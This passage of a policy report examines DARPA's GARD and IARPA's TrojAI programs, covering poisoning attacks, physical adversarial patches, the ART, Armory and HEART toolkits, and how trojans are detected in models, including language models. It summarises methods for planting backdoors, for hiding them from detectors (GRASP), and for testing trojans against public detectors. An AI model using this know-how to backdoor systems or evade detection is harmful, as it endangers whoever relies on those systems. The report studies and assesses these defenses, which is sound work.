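| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 40–90% | Over 70% from the best source network | Over 15%, with 0.5% altered |
| Geiping and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 90% | 8% and 36%, with a tighter pixel limit | – |
| Geiping and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.05% | 80% | – | 1 of 5 runs, with 0.1% altered |
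| Souri and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 85% | 42–63%, using several source networks | – |
| Souri and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.05% | 41–44% | – | – |

The percentages of altered images make the attacks look easier than they are. In nearly all of these tests, every altered image came from the class whose label the attacker wanted the model to give. Huang and colleagues point out that with 1,000 equal classes, a single class is only 0.1 percent of the data. Someone who alters 0.05 percent of ImageNet must therefore control about half the pictures in one class, such as Labradors. When Souri and colleagues altered images from any class of CIFAR-10 instead, the success rate with 1 percent of images altered fell from 85 to 42 percent.

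The results on Google's service are evidence that poisoning can work on an unknown system, but they are modest. Geiping and colleagues tried one target image and allowed pixel changes twice as large as in most of their other tests. The wrong label was the top answer in one of five runs and among the top five answers in all of them. In both papers, the researchers uploaded the poisoned dataset themselves. Getting altered images into a foreign military's training data would be a separate and probably harder problem.

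A camera on a moving vehicle would also never take exactly the picture an attacker chose as the target. The trigger in *Sleeper Agent* avoids this problem, but the researchers pasted it into image files, and a printed version might work less well. The attack's success rate varied widely between pairs of classes, from nearly every image to very few.

A less prominent experiment may be the closest to a military use. Huang and colleagues altered images of birds so that the model would fail to recognize a chosen bird, much as a person might submit altered photographs to a face recognition system to avoid being identified later. The attack worked in every run with birds and in 95 percent of runs with airplanes. But they altered every bird image in the CIFAR-10 training set, or 10 percent of the data. Few attackers could do that, although an army that publishes most of the existing photographs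 of its new vehicle would come closer than most.

### Printed patches and faint patterns

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, produced APRICOT, a set of photographs of adversarial patches. The acknowledgments in *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) do not mention DARPA, so it is unclear whether the agency funded the work. But DARPA, on its program page *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, credits GARD researchers at MITRE and elsewhere with a benchmarking dataset, and ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that GARD used APRICOT.

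Braunegg and colleagues adapted an existing attack on stop signs to make 60 patches, one round and one square for each combination of ten objects and three detectors. In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers took 1,011 phone pictures of the patches in public places. The patches were 10 inches across and typically filled about 2 percent of the picture. They were meant to make a detector report something that was not there, such as a person or a suitcase, so they would be more useful for creating decoys than for hiding a vehicle.

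The researchers pasted the patches into image files and then compared the results with the photographs. These are the results for patches used against the detector they were designed for.

| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, photographed | Any false object, pasted | Any false object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
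| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

When the researchers tested the photographed patches on a different detector, it reported the intended object in 0 to 14 percent of cases and any false object in 15 to 39 percent. Some of those false detections may have little to do with the attack, because the detectors often mistook square patches for kites and round ones for doughnuts, and they might do the same with ordinary colorful cards.

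Larger patches worked much more often. Patches made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended object in 15 percent of the photographs where they filled less than a tenth of the frame, and in all nine photographs where they filled between a tenth and a fifth. Nine photographs is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that a small patch on the ground would have trouble fooling a drone flying far above it.

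Most printed patches are garish because faint patterns don't survive printing and photography. Xu and colleagues set out to make less garish ones. Their attack prints a pattern, photographs it and measures the photograph's effect on the model. It then computes the next change to the pattern as if the printer and camera caused no distortion. This works because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, so the direction of the change is usually right even if its size is wrong. The approximation was several years old, and other researchers had used it to break defenses against digital attacks.

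In a test with six printed images, the classifier recognized five of the originals. It recognized none after the new attack, which changed no pixel by more than 4 on a scale of 255. It recognized three after an ordinary digital attack with the same limit.

The researchers then put patches into 20 street scenes in a driving simulator, adapting the setup of GARD's seventh evaluation. GARD had pasted its patches into finished images, whereas Xu and colleagues had the simulator draw them with realistic light and shadow. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it makes false detections. A faint pattern cut the score from 43.3 to 4.2. An attack without the new technique cut it only to 38.7, even with no limit on pixel changes.

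This was a white-box attack, and the attacker also had to see how the model responded to each new picture. Using it against a foreign drone would require a copy of the drone's model and a similar camera. The large test was a simulation, although the paper's title refers to the physical world.

### The case for adaptive attacks

The best argument for letting a defensive program create attacks is that only attacks can show whether a defense works. By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defenses from leading conferences and defeated all of them. Most of the defended models were no more accurate under attack than undefended ones.

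One of the 13 defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network. A tiny change to the input can then switch different signals on and off, which makes the output jump and leaves the attacker's gradient useless. The model would therefore appear robust in a standard test that follows the gradient, but it may still have a weakness that an attacker can find without a gradient, by only comparing outputs.

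Many researchers who proposed such defenses did test them, but they reused an attack tailored to an older defense without changing it to fit their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that each evaluation needs fresh work and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AI agents have since broken more than a third of the real defenses in *AutoAdvExBench*, so the second conclusion no longer holds.

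Tramèr and colleagues used only tools already in the literature, so GARD's evaluators could have run strong adaptive tests without breaking DARPA's rule, as long as "novel" in that rule meant a new method. DARPA's order to adapt published attacks to new conditions fits that reading.

Even on that reading, the argument does not justify the poisoning papers, which introduced new methods and mainly targeted ordinary training with no defense.

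### Why the rule did not prevent these papers

The simplest explanation is shared funding. University groups combine grants, and students often acknowledge all of them. GARD might have paid for work on defenses while the Navy or another DARPA program paid for the attacks. This is quite plausible for Huang and colleagues, who credit their funders with supporting people, not a specific project. It is less plausible for Souri and colleagues, who say two GARD contracts supported the work itself.

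DARPA may also have changed the contract terms. It had promised to negotiate if there were too few published attacks, and there were clearly too few for poisoning. DARPA wanted GARD to cover poisoned datasets and to use image collections on the scale of ImageNet, but according to Geiping and colleagues, no earlier method could poison a network trained from scratch on a dataset that large while targeting a particular image. However, *MetaPoison* appeared only a year after the deadline for GARD proposals, which left little time to discover a shortage, renegotiate a contract and do the research. An amended contract would show whether the terms changed.

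GARD's status as fundamental research explains why the teams could publish, but not why they developed the attacks. DARPA barred novel attacks "for use in advancing their research", perhaps to stop teams from inventing attacks that made their own defenses look good. If so, the ban may not have covered attacks studied for their own sake, though this is a generous reading of the wording.

The need for a meaningful test is a better justification. The older clean-label trojan attacks succeeded only about 4 percent of the time, which was too weak to test a defense. *Sleeper Agent* cut accuracy on the targeted class from 91.5 to 13 percent, a loss large enough to measure whether a defense restored accuracy.

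Shared funding and this need for stronger tests probably explain most of what happened, but neither makes the attacks less useful to an attacker. All three poisoning papers came with public code, and Huang and colleagues also offered altered images for download. Once an attack was published, GARD's testbed contractor was free to add it to its library.

### How well the defenses did

DARPA's public list of GARD's outputs includes software, data and training materials but no scores for defenses, so it is unclear whether any team reached the 2019 targets. The target for the final phase was to recover 95 percent of the accuracy lost to an attack. Nearly three years after the call, GARD's researchers were still working on how to measure defenses properly. According to ExecutiveGov, program manager Bruce Draper said in December 2021 that the goal was to help them get better at evaluating their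 own systems.

The attack papers give some idea of how older defenses would have done. Souri and colleagues tested several on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 92% |
| Spectral signatures, which removes statistically unusual images | 37% | 90% |
| Activation clustering, which looks for odd patterns inside the network | 15% | 72% |
| Differentially private training, which limits the influence of each image | 13% | 70% |

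A rough calculation puts these results on GARD's scale. Without a defense, accuracy was 92 percent on clean images and 13 percent on triggered ones, so a perfect defense would recover 79 points. With private training, the model's accuracy on triggered images was probably no higher than the 70 percent it scored on clean ones, so this defense could recover at most 57 of the 79 points, or 0.72. The same reasoning gives activation clustering at most 0.75. Spectral signatures kept accuracy on clean images high, but the attack still succeeded 37 percent of the time. Accuracy on triggered images was therefore at most 63 percent, so the defense recovered at most 50 points, or 0.63. Private training and activation clustering might just have met GARD's second-phase target of 0.7, but none of the three defenses could have reached 0.95.

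Defenses against printed patches appeared to work much better. Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector on artificial scenes with patches pasted in, and it found 98 percent of the real patches in APRICOT's test photographs. A detector trained on patches of random noise did equally well, which suggests that both mostly learned to spot bright, busy squares and circles. Others have since used the photographs to develop defenses. *Segment and Complete* (2021), for example, adds precise outlines of the patches to them and tests a method for finding and removing the patches.

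Braunegg and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew about such a detector could probably avoid it by making patches look more like natural scenes. Xu and colleagues later made patches with no obvious pattern to detect, but left tests against existing defenses to future work.

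## The attack software GARD released and who took it up, 2021 to 2026

In December 2021, GARD's researchers put the program's testing tools in a public repository. The main software was the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defenses that began at IBM, and Armory, a testbed from the contractor Two Six Technologies that runs those attacks in standard scenarios. Both have the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change and use them. DARPA (2021) hoped that open testing would strengthen defenses. It also pointed researchers to the APRICOT photographs and to practice defenses from Google Research with known flaws. Working out why those defenses fail is good training for both evaluators and attackers.

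### What ART does and what GARD added

IBM introduced ART, which its Dublin laboratories developed, in April 2018 (Muppidi 2018), ten months before DARPA called for GARD proposals.

An attack needs the target model's output for a given input and, if it is a white-box attack, the gradient. ART gets these through an estimator, a wrapper that gives every model the same interface whichever software its developers used. A programmer can then write an attack once and run it on any compatible model. This adds nothing to the science of attacks, but it saves a lot of labor. With 20 attacks and 10 models, for example, programmers write 20 attacks and 10 wrappers instead of up to 200 separate combinations.

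In March 2026, Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* counted more than 55 attacks and more than 30 defenses in the toolbox. Besides evasion and poisoning, the attacks include extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and inference, in which the attacker learns about the records in its training data. Version 1.4, from 2020, was the first to cover all four types, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*.

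GARD probably did not pay for the last two, because DARPA had excluded data theft, privacy and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) from the program. Extraction would still be useful to someone planning a transfer attack, since the copied model can serve as the substitute. So GARD may have contributed little to a part of ART that is useful to attackers.

GARD paid for work on ART. According to VentureBeat's *When is ART useful*, Nathalie Baracaldo Angel, who manages AI security at IBM, said that DARPA had funded the company to maintain and extend ART. She also said that ART had added attacks and defenses for several kinds of data since 2018, and support for object detection, object tracking and audio. In 2021, DARPA described GARD's additions as datasets, an evaluation methodology and "entire processes". Neither Angel nor DARPA specified in these accounts which attacks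 GARD money paid for. But GARD's tests needed attacks on detectors, trackers and audio models, so the program very likely paid for some of them.

### Armory's ready-made tests

An Armory user writes a configuration file that names a dataset, a model, an attack and a defense. One command runs the test and saves the results. Armory uses ART's format for all attacks and defenses, so the user can switch to a different attack or defense by editing the file. The test runs in a container, which packages the software the test needs so that others can repeat it more easily.

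The scenarios include speech recognition, speaker identification, action recognition in video and pedestrian tracking in a driving simulator. Some use what the documentation calls "custom" versions of known patch attacks, which compute how the patch would look in the scene's lighting and perspective. DARPA had ordered this kind of adaptation in 2019.

APRICOT's patches were already printed, so nobody could redesign them to beat a new defense. A later dataset, Dynamic APRICOT, solves this with photographs of green screens taken at different distances, heights and angles. The software replaces each green screen with a new patch and adjusts it to the light. In results from Armory's *Scenarios*, one attack made the detector report the intended object 99 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for APRICOT's printed patches against the same type of detector. The attacks and patch sizes differed,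 but the gap is a reason to distrust success rates for patches that nobody has printed.

Armory's *Poisoning* lists four main types of poisoning: dirty-label attacks, which use wrongly labeled images as BadNets did; clean-label attacks with a visible trigger; Witches' Brew; and Sleeper Agent. GARD had helped fund the papers behind the last two attacks and then turned them into standard tests. Armory also has four attacks on object detectors, together called BadDet, that can make a detector miss an object, report one that isn't there or misidentify one. In the audio version of the dirty-label attack, the trigger can be a whistle or a clap.

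These tests save an attacker work, but they are not ready-to-use weapons. The documentation calls the format of the poisoning files "complex and disorganized" and warns that some tests can run out of memory. The tests also give the user control over the training data, which an outside attacker would not have.

### Satellite and radar images

Although GARD's rules kept out military data and systems, Armory's scenarios include several tasks that an intelligence analyst would recognize.

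One scenario uses RESISC-45, a public dataset of overhead scenes in 45 classes. An early version of the documentation describes the target as a real-time system for classifying overhead imagery, with a human operator who watches passively or not at all. The attacker may want to avoid detection or "divert attention or resources to scenes that are otherwise uninteresting". To imitate a physical attack, the evaluators computed one pattern in advance for use on many images. A faint pattern over the whole image cut accuracy from 93 to 6 percent, and a patch covering up to a quarter of the image cut it to 23 percent.

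The baseline defense was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and may remove some of the attack. It raised accuracy under the faint pattern to 40 percent, recovering 34 of the 87 lost percentage points. It gave no useful protection against the patch, where accuracy was 21 percent. These results overstate how well the defense works, because the attacker had designed the patterns for the undefended model.

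Another scenario uses xView, a set of satellite images with 62 classes of object. On 100 test images, a patch 75 pixels wide cut the detector's average precision from 28.4 to 7.1 out of 100. The other patch method the evaluators tried left it at 17.3 or more. If each pixel covered 30 centimeters of ground, as in sharp commercial satellite images, a 75-pixel patch would be more than 22 meters wide, which an army could paint on a roof but would find too big to carry easily on a truck.

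The radar test looks the most alarming, but it leaves out the difficulty of attacking a real satellite. It uses So2Sat, a dataset that pairs radar and optical satellite images of the same places, and a model that sorts them into 17 climate zones. Armory's *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation* reports that a patch covering 5 percent of the image, in either the radar or the optical data, reduced accuracy from 58.3 percent to zero. JPEG compression did not help. The attacker edited the data files directly, whereas doing the same to a real radar satellite would mean changing the echoes that reach it, which is much harder.

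Armory also has simulated overhead views with color and depth data, for testing patches on object detectors. All of these scenarios use public or simulated images and name no military system, so GARD seems to have followed the literal terms of its restriction, but the tasks are close to military ones. Two Six later wrote that GARD "focused on government and military use cases", in a description of Armory's successor reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, a page of an open-source software index. That description is hard to reconcile with DARPA's account of GARD as basic research. It may be marketing, since Two Six also had an Army contract by then, but it suggests that the contractor saw the military applications as central.

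### US military testing

The Pentagon's operational test office listed the tools on its website in May 2022, with a summary of DARPA's project. In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office behind GARD, said the agency had given some of the program's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department. Turek called the tools defenses and said the department could customize them for its own needs, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending.

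Turek did not list the tools, but other records connect both ART and Armory to a CDAO program called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Two Six rebuilt Armory as a simpler package, armory-library, and credits both its GARD contract and an Army contract for JATIC. The new package is easier to fit into other software but covers less. It specializes in evasion attacks, and its developers left poisoning attacks for future releases.

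IBM, working with JATIC, made a military edition of ART called HEART (Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox). HEART offers a selection of ART's methods, which its documentation describes as "operation-ready" and tailored to Defense Department uses. It also includes guides and an application for people who write little code. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a presentation on the toolkit, gives drones and surveillance as examples of those uses.

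Some of the methods suit physical attacks on systems whose inner workings are secret. HEART's developers added a black-box patch attack, according to Safety CLI's *heart-library*. The glossary also describes GRAPHITE, which designs patches that can be applied as stickers and tries to make them work from different angles and in different light. GRAPHITE can work when the attacker sees only the model's output label.

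The software's documented purpose is testing. IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* describes it as a way to find weaknesses during test and evaluation. These records don't show anyone using it on a foreign system, though the code would run just as well on a foreign model if the tester had a copy.

The transfer also gave the US only a limited advantage over its rivals, because HEART is public and a foreign laboratory can download the same patch attacks that an American tester uses. An exclusive American capability would have to come from customized versions, data or test results that the Pentagon has not released.

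The tools had not solved the military's testing problem either. When DARPA sought proposals for its red-team program SABER in March 2025, there was still no way to assess the security of AI in deployed military systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025).

### Software that imitates attackers

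ART also spread through tools for security professionals. In 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, a program that automates attacks on AI systems. According to Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), the first release was a layer on top of ART and TextAttack, a similar library for attacks on language software. Counterfit had started as a collection of scripts for attacking individual models, and Microsoft's red team was routinely using it on the company's own AI services.

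The layer makes the attacks easier to use for people who know how to break into computers but not how machine learning works. Microsoft designed it to resemble Metasploit, a standard tool for testing network security, and promoted it for scanning many models at once. The company had surveyed 28 organizations and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their AI.

Microsoft's *Counterfit*, however, is poor evidence that GARD's own contributions spread. Its listed image attacks include evasion and model theft but not poisoning or adversarial patches, the two areas where GARD added most to what was available. One of the three sample image models is named "satellite", and the other two read handwritten digits. The satellite model shows that overhead imagery is convenient for demonstrations, but it doesn't show that Microsoft had a foreign satellite system in mind.

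MITRE, which had produced APRICOT and other data for GARD, worked with Microsoft to release a plug-in called Arsenal in March 2023. It connects Counterfit to CALDERA, MITRE's program for imitating hackers. Users could now include ART's attacks in a simulated break-in, alongside steps such as scanning the victim's network for services. MITRE (2023) said the plug-in would let security staff imitate attacks on machine learning without a deep background in the subject. Its stated purpose was to help defenders prepare, but it also lowers the skill attackers need.

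MITRE has acknowledged this risk in ATLAS, its public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. The entry on attackers who obtain published attack code, as reproduced in MITRE's *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations*, names ART and two other research libraries as software that "can be weaponized by an adversary". A copy on another site, insidejob's *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations*, labels the technique "realized", meaning that someone has observed it in real attacks. But the technique covers any published attack code and even tools with other purposes, so the label does not show that anyone has attacked a real system with ART.

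### Use in other countries

ART has had foreign connections from the start, since IBM developed it in Ireland. KIOS, a research center at the University of Cyprus, lists it among tools for evaluating robustness. When Microsoft released Counterfit, its announcement quoted a researcher at the European aircraft maker Airbus who welcomed open-source tools for testing AI security. The list and the quote show interest in research and testing respectively, but not that KIOS or the Airbus researcher ran ART, let alone attacked anyone with it.

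These examples don't show whether institutions linked to the Chinese military have used ART, Armory or APRICOT. The best public evidence would be research papers that name the tools in their methods. Such a paper would show that the tools were used for research, and its choice of target would help indicate the purpose. Testing a Chinese model against ART's attacks would be much like GARD's own work, while optimizing a patch against a detector chosen to resemble an American one would be closer to preparing an attack. A paper that used only APRICOT's photographs might well be about defense, since *Segment and Complete* used them for that purpose.

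The absence of such papers would prove little, because the MIT license does not require users to disclose how they use the code, and a military laboratory has good reasons not to publish its most useful results. The tools are public, so any such laboratory can obtain them.

### What the counts show, and the tools' condition

Software indexes record how often people download the tools and how many GitHub users have starred them, which is roughly like bookmarking them. The figures below come from copies made at different times between 2024 and 2026.

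| Software | Last recorded code change | Stars | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | About December 2025 | About 6,000 | 9,446 a week |
| Armory, original version | January 2024 | 183 | 227 a month |
| armory-library | July 2025 | 18 | 61 a month, later 3 a week |
| Counterfit | – | 842 | – |
| Arsenal | August 2023 | 85 | – |

The download figure for ART comes from Cloudsmith's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* and the original Armory's from ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*. At those rates, people or machines downloaded ART about 180 times as often as Armory, so most of ART's users probably came to it without Armory. ART also had more than 1,700 stars by 2020, before DARPA publicized GARD's tools, so GARD alone cannot explain its present popularity.

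Download counts cannot show who used the software or why. An automated system that reinstalls ART every night can add hundreds of downloads a year, while an intelligence agency could download it once and copy it to a closed network. Three downloads a week for armory-library suggest it has little public following, but they don't measure use inside the Pentagon. Citations are more informative because a reader can check whether a paper used the tool or only mentioned it. But citations leave out secret work, and a citation to ART does not show that the researchers needed anything GARD had paid for.

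Of these tools, only ART has both a large public following and signs of activity within the past year or so. Its developers were still adding evasion attacks around the end of 2024, after GARD had ended, according to the release notes for *ART 1.19.0*. Version 1.20.1 followed in July 2025. On June 9, 2026, OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* listed the code as last updated 180 days earlier, so development may have slowed.

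Two Six stopped developing the original Armory and directed outsiders to armory-library, whose code had changed as recently as July 2025. Arsenal's last recorded change, by contrast, came five months after its release. According to a copy of CALDERA's documentation on ecosyste.ms, CALDERA's developers neither include Arsenal by default nor maintain it. MITRE has since worked on imitating attacks on AI-enabled systems in a newer project, whose first scenarios used prompt injection, meaning hidden or misleading instructions to a chatbot. GARD's attacks on images and sound are of little use in such scenarios.

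releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a vulnerability in ART itself, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, in versions up to 1.20.1. One component loads a model's weights without blocking code that an attacker may have put in the file. A tester who used that component to examine a suspicious foreign model could end up running the attacker's code.

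## TrojAI's trojaned models and what they teach an attacker, 2019 to 2026

TrojAI's most reusable output was a collection of models that already contained attacks, while GARD's was attack code. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI's test teams trained 19,264 models for the program's competitions and planted trojans in about half of them. The models are not weapons themselves, because no army will run another group's toy traffic-sign classifier on a drone. But research on them shows which trojans detectors miss and how to search a finished model for an input that makes it fail.

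### How the rounds worked

The program ran in rounds from June 2020 to the end of 2024. For each round, a test team trained a set of models on the same task, published some of them as training material and kept the rest on NIST's computers. Performers submitted detection software, and NIST ran it on the hidden models in virtual machines with no network connection. The scores went on a public leaderboard, which was also open to outside teams that registered with an institutional contact.

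| Type of model | Datasets | Models | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older text models | 6 | 6,882 | Judging whether a review is positive |
| Image classifiers | 6 | 6,790 | Naming traffic signs |
| Malware and network-traffic models | 6 | 2,568 | Telling malicious PDF files from harmless ones |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 4 | 1,912 | Crossing a grid without stepping in lava |
| Object detectors | 2 | 918 | Locating objects in photographs |
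| Large language models | 3 | 194 | Answering questions |

Training language models from scratch was so expensive that the test teams fine-tuned public ones, the largest of which had 9 billion parameters.

The published training sets contain 8,770 models in total. The test teams also trained 28,235 models that they never used in a round, either because they were extras or because their accuracy or trojan success rate was too low. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* offers these unused models to the public but warns that they may be poorly trained.

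The rejected models are informative because the admission thresholds were high. In the language-model round of April 2024, every trigger in a trojaned model had to produce the planted response more than 95 percent of the time. The model also had to score above 38 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. In a 2023 question-answering round, models had to score above 0.75 out of 1 both on answering normal questions correctly and on giving the planted answer when the trigger was present. The competitions therefore measured how well software finds strong, reliable trojans.

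IARPA wanted detectors that users could easily build into their own systems. NIST published the software that ran the tests and sample code for packaging a detector. Official submissions had to include a way to retrain the detector on a new set of models. This kept the detectors usable after their rounds ended, and it would also help an agency that wanted to retrain one on models resembling a foreign system.

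### From colored polygons to convoys

For the early image rounds, the test team pasted a traffic sign onto a street photograph, put a colored polygon on the sign and changed the label. It also put the polygon on other kinds of sign and left those labels correct. This taught the model to misread one kind of sign when it had the polygon on it and to ignore the polygon on other kinds, which makes the trojan harder to find by accident.

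Later triggers were more varied. Some polygons worked only in a certain color or on a certain part of the sign. The team also used filters that tinted the whole picture, which a search for a small suspicious patch is likely to miss. Triggers for object detectors could add false boxes to an image, or move, relabel or delete the boxes around real objects. In one photograph the trigger was in a roundabout, where a viewer could mistake it for public art.

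Triggers in text were words or short phrases. Common idioms look more natural than random words but are more likely to set off a trojan by accident. The team trained the first language models on fixed phrases, so the models could reveal their own triggers. Given the word "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words. In later models, the trigger changed the character of the answer instead. One model answered the question correctly and then added an advertisement for a fictional product, often one absent from its training data.

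The trojans in security software are closer to a real attack. One round used small networks that classify PDF files from 135 measurements, such as the number of pages. The test team worked out which measurements mattered most to a clean detector, set 3 to 30 of them to chosen values in some harmless files, and left the labels correct. A detector trained on these files learned to associate the combination with harmless files, so malware with the same combination was more likely to pass. The team kept only changes that it could turn back into a valid PDF. For network traffic, it altered the contents of packets but not their headers, so that the packets would still work.

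An attacker would still have to get the altered files into a foreign detector's training data. That may be easier than tampering with a military's image collection, because makers of security software gather samples from many outside sources. But these detectors were simple, and the Android apps used in another round were old, dating from 2010 to 2012.

The trigger with the most obvious military use was a pattern of movement. In a simulation, a wheeled robot drove to a green target and avoided a red obstacle while other objects wandered nearby. If those objects flanked or tailed the robot, it drove at the obstacle instead. Reese and colleagues compare the task to an uncrewed boat navigating a harbor. An attacker would need control over the robot's training, but could then trigger the trojan with a few vehicles moving in formation, without access to the robot's sensors or software. Nobody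 in the program tested it on a physical machine.

### Weight analysis

Performers settled on two main ways to find trojans. Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model:

1. The software computes summary numbers for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread.
2. It does the same for many models that the researchers know to be clean or trojaned.
3. A separate classifier learns which numbers distinguish the two groups.
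4. That classifier estimates the probability that a new model contains a trojan.

A method from the University of California San Diego shows why a trojan can leave a trace in a model's weights. The last layer of a typical image classifier has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one class, that class has to cover a much wider range of features than the others, so its row tends to have a larger total. Suppose the totals for five classes are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 4.8. Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for outliers, divides the gap between 4.8 and the nearest value, 2.3, by the full range of 2.8.

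Q = (4.8 − 2.3) / (4.8 − 2.0) = 0.89

With five values, a Q above about 0.82 marks an outlier at 99 percent confidence. The test points to the class that the trojan produces but does not reveal the trigger.

Weight analysis is fast. A team from the International Computer Science Institute in California checked a whole round of PDF malware detectors in about ten minutes. It also works well on models fine-tuned from a known public model, because the software can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed.

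Its accuracy fell as models grew. A large network has more spare capacity, so a trojan can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few conspicuous ones. The software also has to process more numbers and needs more example models to learn from, which are expensive to make at that size. Reese and colleagues caution that differences between network designs may explain part of the decline.

Someone planting a trojan could also run public detectors on the finished model before releasing it, much as malware authors test their programs against antivirus software.

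### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the trojan. For images, the software starts with an arbitrary patch, places it on clean pictures and uses the gradient to improve it. In its basic form, it looks for

the patch that minimizes average L(f(x with patch), target class) + λ × size of patch

The first term is small when the patch makes the model output the target class. The second penalizes large patches, and λ sets how much size matters. The software repeats the search for different target classes and compares the results. If nine classes of traffic sign each need a patch covering a third of the sign, but the tenth needs one covering only a twentieth, the tenth is suspicious. Finally, the software tests how often the patch works and classifies it as planted or not.

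Scanning an object detector takes many searches because the software must consider every pair of classes and many possible boxes. Older scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, when the limit was 10 minutes. ODSCAN, developed by a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, tries many boxes briefly and continues only with the promising ones. It finished in a few hundred seconds.

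Text is harder because an attacker cannot adjust a word slightly. PICCOLO, from the same team, replaces the unknown word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities gradually. This finds likely trigger words without reconstructing the exact phrase.

Teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities to suit the program's original logarithmic score. The program later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the best scores Reese and colleagues list under each method.

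| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Lava-grid agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lava-grid agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic models, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
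| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Several of the scores in the last column come from methods that do not produce a trigger. For the lava-grid agents, SRI International measured how strongly small changes to an input affect the agent's decisions. For the language models, the Purdue team's BAIT searched for the planted response. It tried each word fragment in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and checked whether the model continued the same way regardless of the prompt. An attacker who learned the response from BAIT would still not know which phrase triggers it.

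The perfect score in the language-model round also seems to conflict with the report's warning that language models have too many possible inputs for the traditional methods. The detectors probably scored so well because the task was narrow. The hidden set had 12 models, and their trojans paired fixed phrases with fixed responses. If six of the 12 were trojaned, a random ranking would put all six above the clean ones only once in 924 tries, so the detectors clearly worked, but on the kind of trojan that a language model reproduces almost word for word. In February 2024, program manager Kristopher Reese told IARPA that models "can be trojaned with relative ease" and that detection was harder, especially in larger models.

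When trigger inversion produces a pattern, it may be a poor copy of the real trigger. ODSCAN often recovered triggers that worked only 50 to 70 percent of the time, because the test team had trained the models to respond to one exact pattern. Such a copy would still let whoever found it exploit a trojan that someone else had planted.

### Trojans that detectors missed

The program's researchers produced new trojan attacks despite the 2019 rule against them. The clearest case is GRASP, which Reese and colleagues describe among the performers' methods. Its developers studied why gradient searches find triggers so easily. They concluded that an ordinary trojan responds to inputs close to its trigger in a way that helps these searches find it, and they devised a training method that prevents this. The resulting trojans evaded gradient-based trigger inversion and stayed as effective against other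 defenses.

GRASP has a defensive purpose, since designers of detectors need to know when their detectors will fail. It is also a new method for hiding trojans, and it came out of a program to find them. It is useful for attacking another state's AI only if the attacker can train the model or tamper with its training before that state adopts it.

The test teams also tried new kinds of trigger. In one lava-grid round, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, which could occur naturally but rarely did. Such triggers are more realistic than a pattern that an attacker has to insert between a sensor and the model. Ashcraft and Karra had described triggers of this kind, and Ashcraft was on the test team at Johns Hopkins APL. In language models, Grimes and colleagues planted trojans that respond to a topic, such as computer science, rather than to particular words. Grimes was on the Software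 Engineering Institute's test team, but that alone does not show that TrojAI paid for the method.

#### Weaker trojans

Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute used the leftover models to study trojans that work less reliably. They reasoned that such trojans might be harder to notice and could still help an attacker if the trigger appears many times or the model has many users.

For the April 2024 language-model round, they selected 12 models in which every trojan had fallen below the 95 percent threshold and ran each team's best detector on them. Four detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 in the competition. Their scores on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance.

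The results differed for the question-answering models, where the weaker trojans mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the measure, compared with the competition's requirement of more than 0.75. When the researchers reran every detector teams had submitted by March 2024, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05.

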